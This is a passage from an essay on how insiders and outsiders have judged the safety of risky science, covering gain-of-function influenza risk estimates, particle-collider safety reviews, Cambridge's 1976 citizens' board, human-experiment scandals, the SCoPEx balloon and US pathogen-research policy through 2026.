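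The critics had a similar difficulty, because they treated the ferret results as a serious warning about accidents but a poor guide for public health. They answered that if, for example, a quarter of the strains made this way were dangerous to people, the risk would fall only to a quarter of their estimate and would still be very high, while health officials who relied on the results would target the wrong virus three times out of four. This is a good answer on risk but a weaker one on benefits. If officials would otherwise pick the right virus one time in fifty, being right one time in four would help them a great deal.

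The two sides also disagreed about how deadly an escaped virus would be. Fouchier noted that doctors miss mild cases of H5N1, so the true death rate could be far below 60 percent, and that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that no deaths among only six such ferrets was compatible with a true death rate of up to 46 percent.

Neither side was neutral. Fouchier declared that he worked in the field and received government funding for it. In May 2014, before anyone had carried out a formal risk assessment, Lipsitch and Galvani wrote that they expected one to show that the risks were unjustifiable. Not all virologists agreed with Fouchier. Wain-Hobson, who worked in the Institut Pasteur's virology department, criticized the experiments in *The Irrationality of GOF Avian Influenza Virus Research* (2014) and complained that his colleagues would not discuss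 them openly.

Fouchier knew his laboratory better than his critics did, but his risk estimate was probably worse. He multiplied several optimistic guesses together and called the result conservative. The critics' figures span about a thousandfold range, but they reported that range and listed reasons why their estimate might be too high as well as too low.

### An assessment by a third party

The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 and asked for an independent assessment. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the NIH gave the $1.1 million contract to Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, which produced a 1,001-page report in December 2015.

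Gryphon's team compared modified viruses with natural ones. Casagrande (2016) told the government's advisers in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that a modified influenza virus would pose more risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain if it spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of those infected. Every other combination of traits the team considered was less dangerous than the natural 1918 virus. For bird flu, making the virus spread better among people was the only change that increased the risk.

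This settled much of the argument about which experiments deserved concern and gave some support to both insiders and outsiders. Gryphon's staff interviewed researchers about details that only people doing the work knew, such as how often they infected ferrets and how they inactivated samples. But Casagrande said that nobody could convert a virus's spread among ferrets into a specific rate of spread in a human city, which counts against any claim to know that rate from ferret experiments.

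The assessment didn't settle how often accidents happen. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explained that the NIH had asked for the absolute risk, but Gryphon could supply only relative risks because the data needed for absolute ones didn't exist. Human error was the main source of danger. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet the team could find only one source of human error rates from biological laboratories, a study of bites to veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so it took most of its rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

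Virologists worked with dangerous pathogens for decades without producing the figures needed to estimate their own accident risk. Airlines did better after a 1974 crash near Washington killed 92 people. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. The US government then set up a no-fault system for reporting aviation mistakes. Laboratories in many places still have no equivalent, and in 2026 *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* attributed a probable undercount of accidents to the lack of mandatory reporting.

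Even agreed numbers can give very different impressions. Gryphon had estimated that if three unnoticed infections had occurred in 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, these laboratories might together cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, used Gryphon's figures to estimate the risk from modified bird flu:

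- an infection rate of 0.0015 per laboratory-year in ordinary influenza work, multiplied by 0.03 for much stricter containment;
- a 0.004 chance that an infection leads to a pandemic;
- 90 million deaths, if a quarter of the world's population caught the virus and 5 percent of them died.

The first two lines give one pandemic in about 5.6 million laboratory-years, which sounds very safe. Multiplying that probability by the deaths a pandemic would cause gives an average of 16.4 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz observed that no ethics board would approve a human-subjects study expected to kill 16 people a year. The death rate was his own assumption, but his comparison shows why it matters who chooses how to express a risk. In *Detailed response to Fouchier's criticism of my mBio comments* (2015), Klotz complained that Fouchier had disputed his probabilities without addressing his calculation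 of deaths.

Ritterson and Casagrande thought absolute numbers would have helped the debate by letting people compare this risk with others they already accept. Such numbers would have helped, but people would still have had to decide whether the knowledge gained was worth 16 expected deaths a year.

### Physicists and their own colliders

Particle physicists had no relevant accident records when people asked whether their machines might destroy the Earth. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a collider that would smash heavy atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger, including Wit Busza, who led an experiment at the collider.

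The reviewers gave theoretical reasons why a disaster was impossible. They also noted that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Three physicists writing at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used similar evidence to put the chance of disaster below 2 in 100 million.

In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied the upper limit on the risk, 1 in 50 million, by the world's population. With 6 billion people, the limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments might make the true risk much smaller, but he objected to treating the limit itself as good enough, because nobody had shown why people should accept a risk of that size.

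The same questions arose about CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which started up near Geneva in 2008. Five physicists, four of whom worked at CERN, reviewed its safety that year. They relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays, which over the Earth's history have produced as many collisions on the planet as the collider's whole experimental program would if it were repeated about a million times.

Critics objected to this comparison because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough to stay. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the reviewers, and Steven Giddings addressed this objection in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes* (2008). They assumed for the sake of argument that the black holes would never evaporate, although most physicists expected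 them to vanish at once. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If trapped black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, cosmic rays should have destroyed some of these stars long ago, but astronomers can see very old ones.

Another physicist, Rainer Plaga, suggested that this argument might not apply to a black hole that lasted for a limited time and gave off intense radiation. Giddings and Mangano answered that his scenario was internally inconsistent. CERN also had outside physicists on its Scientific Policy Committee examine the safety review, and they endorsed it.

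The physicists' case was much stronger than Fouchier's. Even after assuming the worst about their own theory, they found evidence of safety in the sky, which astronomers with no stake in the collider could check. Fouchier had assumed that his precautions would work and had no comparable evidence of how well they would.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A strong argument can still contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then all at Oxford, pointed out that a risk estimate is really the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full risk is:

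P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). There is a one in a thousand chance (10⁻³) that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). Then:

P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷

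The total is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Improving the calculation to give one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Having someone independent look for mistakes would help more.

Ord and his colleagues divided the possible mistakes into errors in the theory, in the model that applies it and in the calculation. They cited Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954 whose designers assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. It did, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected. Its fallout reached islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bethe had been right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but weapons physicists of the same generation got another calculation badly wrong.

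The formula requires an estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and there may be no good way to make one. An inflated estimate could make almost anything look dangerous. A flaw in the white dwarf argument wouldn't mean that the collider was likely to destroy the Earth, since dangerous black holes would also have to exist, survive and grow quickly. Relying on several arguments is also safer than relying on one. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, but only if the arguments are independent, as with Goldman's experts.

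The formula changes Fouchier's estimate more. He put the yearly chance of an infection that spreads at no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If there is a 1 percent chance that his argument is flawed, and the true risk in that case is 10⁻⁴, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, then the total risk is about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times his estimate. For his figure to be even roughly right, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about one in 3 million, and no one could be that confident in a calculation that uses a guessed factor of 10.

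### How a court could judge a safety case

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without considering whether the machine was safe. In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) asked what a judge should do if such a lawsuit went ahead. The judge could not master the physics in time, and almost every qualified witness would belong to the field. Deferring to physicists would leave the decision with people who wanted the machine to run.

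Johnson proposed that the judge examine how the scientists had produced the safety case. The court could consider how likely the underlying theory was to be wrong and whether the scientists might have made mistakes. It could also ask whether they had been too ready to believe one another or had neglected awkward possibilities, and whether money, careers or loyalty had influenced them. Judges already ask similar questions about accountants and doctors, even though they could not do those jobs themselves.

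He found reasons for concern in the history of the collider arguments. Physicists first said that colliders could not make black holes. When new theories suggested that the Large Hadron Collider might, they said that the black holes would evaporate. After some physicists questioned whether evaporation was certain, the safety case relied on evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars. The reasons changed while the conclusion stayed the same, which might make a judge suspect that the conclusion had come first. But a judge could also conclude that the field had taken its critics seriously and replaced weaker arguments with better ones. The argument from the stars is no weaker because physicists thought of it late, since the stars existed before anyone wanted to build a collider.

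Johnson's questions can therefore help a judge decide how much to trust the people who say a collider is safe, and so choose a reasonable figure for P(flawed), but they can't establish whether the collider is safe. They would also have worked well in the influenza dispute, where a judge with no training in virology could have asked Fouchier where the factor of 10 came from and learned from his article that he had assumed it.

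## How laypeople, legislators and affected communities have overruled researchers

Outsiders have overruled researchers on several kinds of work, though no court has ruled on whether a particle collider is safe. In 1974 Congress set rules for experiments on people. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier gene-splicing experiments at Harvard and MIT. In 2021 an Indigenous organization and three environmental groups helped ground a Harvard climate experiment. These outsiders seldom estimated the danger better than the researchers did, and usually won by changing the question to be decided.

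### A citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard wanted to refit a laboratory for gene-splicing at the P3 level, the second strictest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. Some of its biologists objected, and the Cambridge city council held a hearing on June 23, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Harvard argued that experts had studied the hazards and written rules to contain them. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, loathed Harvard and talked of Frankenstein. In a recording of the hearing, MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the university's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople and didn't understand the abbreviations.

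When asked whether there was zero risk, the scientists answered with probabilities, which was poorly received, according to Cambridge Day (2026). Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, recalls that when scientists paused their work during the city's review, people took it as an admission of guilt. Fredrickson thought the scientists' earlier moratorium had also hurt them, because by restricting themselves they put at risk the freedom they believed research needed.

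Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, told the council that if the people charged with protecting the public from a danger said there was nothing to worry about, "that is the last person that I am willing to trust". GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that King still thinks the scientists who vouched for the research were too invested in it.

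Science for the People's *Current Opinion* recorded that, at a second hearing, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at the P3 and P4 levels. The council also asked for a board to study the question, and later extended the moratorium by another three months.

The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed Cambridge residents "from different walks of life" to the board. In a memo to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two other designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would split into camps competing for the neutral members. A board of biologists would have had the relevant knowledge, but the city was facing the issue only because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he doubted he could find biologists without a settled view. He also mentioned the problem of letting scientists control experiments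 in which they had an interest.

His list of nine included a former mayor, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors and a specialist in urban and environmental policy. It also included the city's health commissioner, a public health nurse and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. None of them did biological research. By the time the board reported, the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, chaired it, and the Harvard Crimson counted eight members.

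The board met twice a week for four months, or roughly 35 times, and heard both sides much as a jury would. Sullivan had given it the power to hire scientific consultants and to ask for laboratory plans and reports from the two universities' safety committees. It agreed unanimously that the research should go ahead at the P3 level under the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions.

The most important extra precaution required every P3 experiment to use bacteria weakened to EK-2, the middle level of biological containment. Hayes told the Crimson that the rule came from a University of Michigan study, and that members wanted it because they expected the NIH to move some experiments from P4 laboratories down to P3. He thought it added a safeguard "at not much trouble to the researcher". Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research,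 had only one reservation, which was that the resulting rules would be strict enough for P4 experiments. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board for educating itself and for its "sober judgement".

Praise from both sides and the later safety record are decent evidence that the board judged competently, but weaker evidence that any group of laypeople would have done as well. Cambridge Day reports that the supporters had the more polished argument as well as the data on their side, so a board swayed by polish would have reached the same verdict. The board also had more expertise than its reputation as a lay board suggests. Sullivan had excluded the people who did the research, but the board still included an infectious-disease specialist and a public health nurse, who had training that many of the biologists at Asilomar lacked.

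The council unanimously made the recommendations law in 1977. Vellucci had proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he voted with the other eight members but filed an affidavit stating that he was still opposed. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes another councillor, Barbara Ackerman, who thought a ban would be futile because scientists would work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighboring town.

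David Clem, who sat on the council, now plays down what it did. He says the city only ruled out germ warfare research at the P4 level and made privately funded researchers follow the NIH's standards. He leaves out the ordinance's smaller changes, which required EK-2 bacteria for P3 work and set up a five-member city committee to oversee the research. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules also required safety training and put laboratory technicians, who handle the cultures every day, on the universities' safety committees.

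Even the part Clem mentions was a substantial change. By the time the biotech companies arrived, Cambridge already regulated privately funded research, which the NIH's guidelines didn't cover. Phillip Sharp, a co-founder of Biogen, says the settled rules removed much of the uncertainty about opening there, and about 130 biotech companies now hold permits from the city. Clem became one of the main developers of the district where they work, so he isn't neutral about how well things turned out. But King, who wanted stronger rules, also calls the ones Cambridge adopted a step forward.

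The delay cost Harvard little, since its new laboratories would not have been ready until about May 1977 anyway. MIT had P3 laboratories waiting.

### Experiments on people and the doctor's conscience

Doctors who experimented on patients had also argued for decades that they should govern their own research. They held that a conscientious investigator was a patient's best protection and that formal rules would mostly get in the way. An insider did much to discredit the first of these beliefs while still holding it.

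In June 1966, Henry Beecher, a professor of anesthesia at Harvard, published *Ethics and Clinical Research* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It described 22 studies in which investigators had endangered patients, often with no sign that the patients knew they were taking part in an experiment. Many of the studies came from leading hospitals and universities. In one, doctors deliberately infected children with hepatitis at an institution for the mentally disabled. Beecher did not name the investigators or ask for a law. He thought patients often could not understand enough to give fully informed consent, and that the more reliable safeguard was an "intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate, responsible investigator".

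Beecher's evidence fits poorly with that conclusion. If eminent doctors at the best hospitals had done these things, and reputable journals had printed the results, conscience had not been enough. Beecher could reply that most investigators behaved well and that most of the failures came from thoughtlessness, which publicity among doctors might cure. But a patient could not tell whether a particular investigator would behave well.

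Laypeople had already intervened in one of the 22 cases that "Ethics and Clinical Research," Henry Beecher's 1966 paper, criticized. In 1963 doctors injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly patients at a Brooklyn hospital to study how their immune systems would respond. The doctors did not tell the patients what the cells were, because they expected the patients' bodies to reject them and thought the word "cancer" would cause needless fear. William Hyman, a lawyer on the hospital's board, sued to see the records, and the state Board of Regents, which had authority over medical licenses, put two of the doctors on probation. The doctors believed the injections were harmless, but the regents held that patients were entitled to know what was going into their bodies, whatever the risk.

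In 1932 the US Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study, observing about 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, of whom about 400 had syphilis. The Service didn't tell the infected men what disease they had, and it kept them from treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study was known within medicine because its doctors published results from 1936 onward.

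Peter Buxtun, who interviewed venereal disease patients for the same agency, complained about the study in 1966 and 1968. The government responded in 1969 by convening a panel almost entirely of doctors, who discussed whether treating the men so late would do them any good. One member argued for treatment, but the panel recommended continuing the study. Buxtun eventually took his documents to the press, and in July 1972 Jean Heller of the Associated Press published the story. The government ended the study within months.

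Senator Edward Kennedy, who later proposed a federal commission for gene-splicing, held hearings in 1973, and the National Research Act followed in July 1974. It required institutions seeking Public Health Service money for research on people to have a board that reviewed the research. The Act also created a national commission to work out the ethical principles. No more than five of its 11 members could have done research on people themselves, so these researchers could not hold a majority.

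The law left researchers much of the daily work of reviewing studies. According to AAUP's *IRB Final Report*, an institutional review board must currently have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are nonscientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The same person could presumably fill both places, so a university's own scientists can still make up most of a board. But they now apply rules they cannot waive, and one of the main rules is that people must normally agree to take part. Some researchers complain that the boards have since become so cautious that they hinder research more than they protect anyone. Even if that is right, the complaint is about how the boards work and does little to restore the case for relying on researchers' consciences.

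The members of the 1969 panel knew far more about syphilis than the people who read about the study in the newspaper three years later. To object to the study, the readers needed to know only that doctors had left men untreated and lied to them about it, and no estimate of how much penicillin would have helped could have answered their objection.

### The balloon over Kiruna

Outsiders stopped the Tuskegee doctors, who had done great harm to their subjects. They also stopped the Harvard researchers planning the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), which would almost certainly have harmed nobody directly.

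SCoPEx concerned solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. One way would be to spread fine particles through the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The atmospheric chemist Frank Keutsch and the physicist David Keith wanted to send a balloon up to about 20 kilometers, release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, mostly powdered limestone, and measure how it spread. Keutsch compared this to watching a drop of ink disperse in an Olympic swimming pool. The experiment was meant to provide measurements that climate models require and that nobody had made.

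In 2019 Harvard set up an outside advisory committee to review the project's science, finances, legal position and public engagement. The team planned a first flight in June 2021 from Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, to test the balloon's steering and communications. The flight would carry no particles or equipment to release them. The Keutsch Group pointed out that there had been more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019, and promised not to fly without the committee's approval.

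Almost everyone agreed that Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment posed very little physical risk. Legal Planet's *UCLA Law Faculty Weigh In on Solar Geoengineering Experiment at Harvard* (2020) described its "tiny scale and negligible physical risks" but also reported that forty environmental and civil-society groups opposed it. SilverLining, a group that promotes research on climate interventions, argued in its *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment* that no public engagement or other nonscientific review should directly influence a small experiment. It wanted a separate political process to deal with the wider effects on society.

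The Saami Council represents organizations of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. In February 2021 it and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee. In their letter, Saami Council's *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021), they objected that the team had arranged the flight without, as far as they knew, talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers or the Saami. They also objected that Harvard had appointed a committee made up almost entirely of US citizens and residents to judge it. They refused to treat the test flight as separate from the particle release it was meant to make possible. The letter hardly mentions what a balloon might do to Kiruna.

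They worried mostly about what the research might lead to. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years, but the particles would fall out within about two years, so a world that relied on them would have to keep replacing them. If a war or an economic collapse interrupted the supply, the warming they had masked would return quickly, an effect known as termination shock. The prospect of a cheap fix might also tempt governments to put off cutting emissions.

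The letter quotes the research team's comments on the committee's draft plan for public engagement. The team said that no single project should have to answer whether solar geoengineering is ethical, who should decide on it or whether research is a slippery slope to using it. It argued that other fields had not faced such a test, so it "should not be the burden for solar geoengineering research". The signatories replied that those questions had to be answered first because the technology would affect the whole world.

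The team had a reasonable point. If every experiment had to wait for an answer to the largest questions about its field, very little research would start, and the letter's demand for "full, global consensus" would give any one country a veto. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist quoted in Northeastern University's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, called stopping experiments that are harmless in themselves "a very dangerous precedent". He also feared that a desperate government might one day rush to use the technology without knowing its effects, and the letter doesn't account for the risks of such ignorance.

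But the team's argument also left the large questions to a process that didn't yet exist. Raymond Pierrehumbert, a planetary physicist at Oxford and one of the project's leading critics, raised this objection in a debate with Keutsch on an Undark podcast (2025). He accepted that the physical hazard of such experiments was not the main issue. He worried that outdoor tests develop equipment that would make large-scale use easier, while nobody had the authority to say which experiments were allowed. Keutsch replied that SCoPEx's equipment would not have been useful at a larger scale, but admitted that other projects' equipment might be.

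Critics of an experiment can rely on the authority of science as readily as its supporters. In his debate with Keutsch, Pierrehumbert argued that people who understand a technology scientifically are in some ways best placed to see its implications, and he doubted that specialists in governance understood them better than he did. Keutsch, by contrast, said that as a scientist he had "no mandate to make decisions" about whether to use geoengineering.

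### How the experiment ended

The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that ran the launch site, announced in early March 2021 that it would make the final decision on the SCoPEx test flight and would fly only if the test was legal and "ethically appropriate". At the end of the month, the advisory committee recommended consulting people in Sweden before any SCoPEx research took place there. The company then called off the flight, and AFP's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) quotes its explanation that "the scientific community is divided regarding geoengineering".

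Why the whole project ended is less clear. The consultation never took place. The researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing the experiment. Shaw and Stock gave no reason in *An Update on SCoPEx*. Keutsch told a reporter, in an email quoted by Scientific American, that it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". Undark's hosts say the opposition in Sweden caused the plan to collapse. SRM360's *SCoPEx* treats the Saami Council's part even in the 2021 cancellation as speculation. That seems too cautious, since the committee recommended the kind of consultation that the letter had complained was missing. The council's influence on the decision three years later is much less certain.

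A former chair of the committee drew lessons from the affair in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024). Harvard had created the committee several years after the project began, so its members could not influence the early choices, and outsiders suspected that its job was to justify a decision already made. Other committee members also criticized improvised oversight. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that standard rules, set in advance, could reduce such conflicts.

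### Which question the outsiders decided

SCoPEx is the clearest case of outsiders changing the question. They accepted the researchers' estimate of the physical risk but made it irrelevant by asking who had agreed to the development of a technology that might alter everyone's climate. Similarly, when the doctors in the Brooklyn cancer case said the injections were safe, the regents asked whether the patients knew what they were being injected with.

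Tuskegee fits this pattern less well. The men's lack of consent was a different question from the one the 1969 panel had discussed, but withholding treatment was indefensible by any ordinary medical standard. Heller and Buxtun succeeded mainly by telling the public what the specialists already knew. Outsiders can therefore overrule insiders without changing the question, if the insiders' conduct looks indefensible once the public learns of it.

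The people in Cambridge who most wanted to move the debate beyond laboratory safety lost. Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city, which was the same safety question that the biologists had discussed at Asilomar. Nobody asked the board whether people ought to redesign living things. The council rejected Vellucci's ban, and the board then largely accepted the specialists' answer. But Harvard and MIT now had to persuade people who lived near the laboratories and had nothing to gain from the experiments, and those people could add a precaution simply because it was cheap.

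In each case some insiders helped the outsiders. Wald and King opposed their colleagues in Cambridge, Beecher and Buxtun exposed abuses in medicine, and Pierrehumbert supplied scientific arguments against SCoPEx. Sullivan and the Swedish Space Corporation both said the matter should not be left to scientists because the scientists disagreed. Open disagreement weakens the claim that only insiders can judge, because somebody then has to decide which insiders to believe.

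Changing the question doesn't guarantee a good answer. The Cambridge board spent four months on its question and produced rules that lasted. In Sweden the flight was called off before the consultation could begin, so nobody found out what the Saami or other Swedes would have said after hearing both sides. One of the project's lead investigators concluded that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way", a remark the committee's former chair quotes with alarm.

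## How the US government took over judgement of dangerous pathogen research

In 2011, virologists, their universities and their funding agencies could decide almost alone whether an experiment with a dangerous pathogen should go ahead. By the end of July 2026, the US government had banned federal funding for a class of these experiments and ordered an outside body to review the doubtful ones. It took over this judgement in stages, often by changing the definition of the research that needed review. But the investigator still judges every project first, because someone has to decide whether it fits the definition before anyone else reviews it.

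### The influenza papers and the virologists' own pause

Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their bird flu experiments before the government asked whether the work was too dangerous. By late 2011 the two teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review them. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. After the teams revised their papers, the board reversed its advice in March 2012, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year.

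The board could only advise, and only on publication. Nobody had asked it whether the teams should do the experiments in the first place.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on this kind of work, to give themselves time to explain its benefits and safeguards. The pause lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government issued new rules the month after it ended. Like the gene-splicing moratorium of 1974, the pause had no legal force, and the researchers decided when to end it. But Berg had postponed his most worrying experiment, whereas the influenza researchers stopped after they had made the viruses that caused the alarm.

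The government had meanwhile begun to write its own rules. In March 2012 it told funding agencies to look for "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could misuse to do serious harm. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A second policy in 2014 extended oversight to universities, and NIH required institutions doing such work to set up a standing review committee by September 24, 2015. These committees had to identify the risky projects, so a researcher's own institution still made the first judgement.

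### Review by the health department

In October 2014 the government paused funding for research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. Officials chose the scope and length of this pause, whereas virologists had chosen those of their own earlier one. During the pause, Gryphon Scientific assessed the risks and the NSABB worked on recommendations. In 2016 the board proposed extra oversight for a small subset of the research it called "gain-of-function research of concern", which could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

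The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, adopted a new review framework. Before funding a project that might enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential, the NIH had to refer the project to a review group at the department. The group could only make recommendations, so the NIH still made the final funding decision. NIH staff also decided which projects to refer.

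*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NIH had referred only four projects to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for review by July 2025. Researchers changed three of them to make them acceptable, and the fourth was not funded. Over much of the same period, the NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the agents on the dual-use list. Most of those were probably never candidates for HHS review, so the contrast doesn't prove that the NIH overlooked any, but outsiders had no good way to check. In 2023 the GAO had asked HHS to standardize the terms it used to identify such projects and to tell the public more about who reviewed them and how. HHS had still not done so in December 2025.

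The rules also covered only federally funded research. When critics questioned a Boston University study in 2022, university officials replied that the rules didn't apply because the study wasn't federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

The NSABB began discussing further reforms in January 2020 but set them aside because of the pandemic. Regardless of its disputed origin, COVID-19 strengthened the case for a wider definition. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) point out that the virus caused a global catastrophe although it killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected. A definition that required high virulence might have excluded such a virus.

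In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the dual-use and pandemic rules. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) reports that the policy required special review of more studies but was narrower than an earlier proposal. Lipsitch, whose risk estimates had conflicted with Fouchier's, gave the policy an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky projects.

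### The executive order of 2025

The 2024 policy never properly took effect. NIH (2025) planned to apply it from May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. The order directed agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Agency heads would decide which research qualified, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, and violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

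In June the NIH told the researchers it funded to say by the end of the month whether their grants complied. Scientists therefore had to start by classifying their own work, even under an order meant to restrict them. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) quotes the agency's broad definition, which covered research that could cause disease by making any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible.

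*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese translation of a *Science* article, reports that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is serious, but few scientists expect it to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not involve working directly with a pathogen. The experiments had not become more dangerous, and most of them would probably not have needed the department's review under the definition in the 2017 framework.

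### The procedure in the 2026 policy

The replacement came in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and released on July 28. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and for life-science research in countries of concern or by their institutions abroad. It also creates a category of *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government may fund after an outside review. A project goes through the following steps:

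1. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge, decides whether the project falls into either category and signs a statement to that effect. A statement that it doesn't is a self-attestation.
2. If the project might qualify, the investigator and a committee at the same institution write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before applying for money. The committee must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, and none may have a conflict of interest. Another official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
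3. The funding agency checks the statements for the proposals it is considering and looks for risky projects that investigators have missed.
4. For a project that might qualify, the investigator and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
5. A single independent third-party review body, serving the whole government, studies these documents and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. The agency then decides whether to fund the project.
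6. Once the work starts, the committee checks it at least once a year. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and report this within 24 hours.
7. The review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of the negative statements each year. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and any new federal life-science money for up to five years.

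Suppose a microbiologist wants to study how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a drug. If she signs a statement that the work could not seriously harm society, and her institution and the funding agency agree, the review body may never look at it. If she says it might, the project could wait months for a recommendation. She knows the bacterium better than anyone else involved, but wanting the grant gives her a reason to understate the risk.

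Insiders therefore control most of what the review body sees. Even at the maximum audit rate, a wrong statement has a 75 percent chance of escaping audit that year, and the policy allows the body to audit none. An audit helps only if the auditor can recognize the mistake. The penalties may still keep researchers honest, especially since they can apply to someone who merely fails to notice that a project has become dangerous. But they also give cautious researchers a reason to drop harmless projects.

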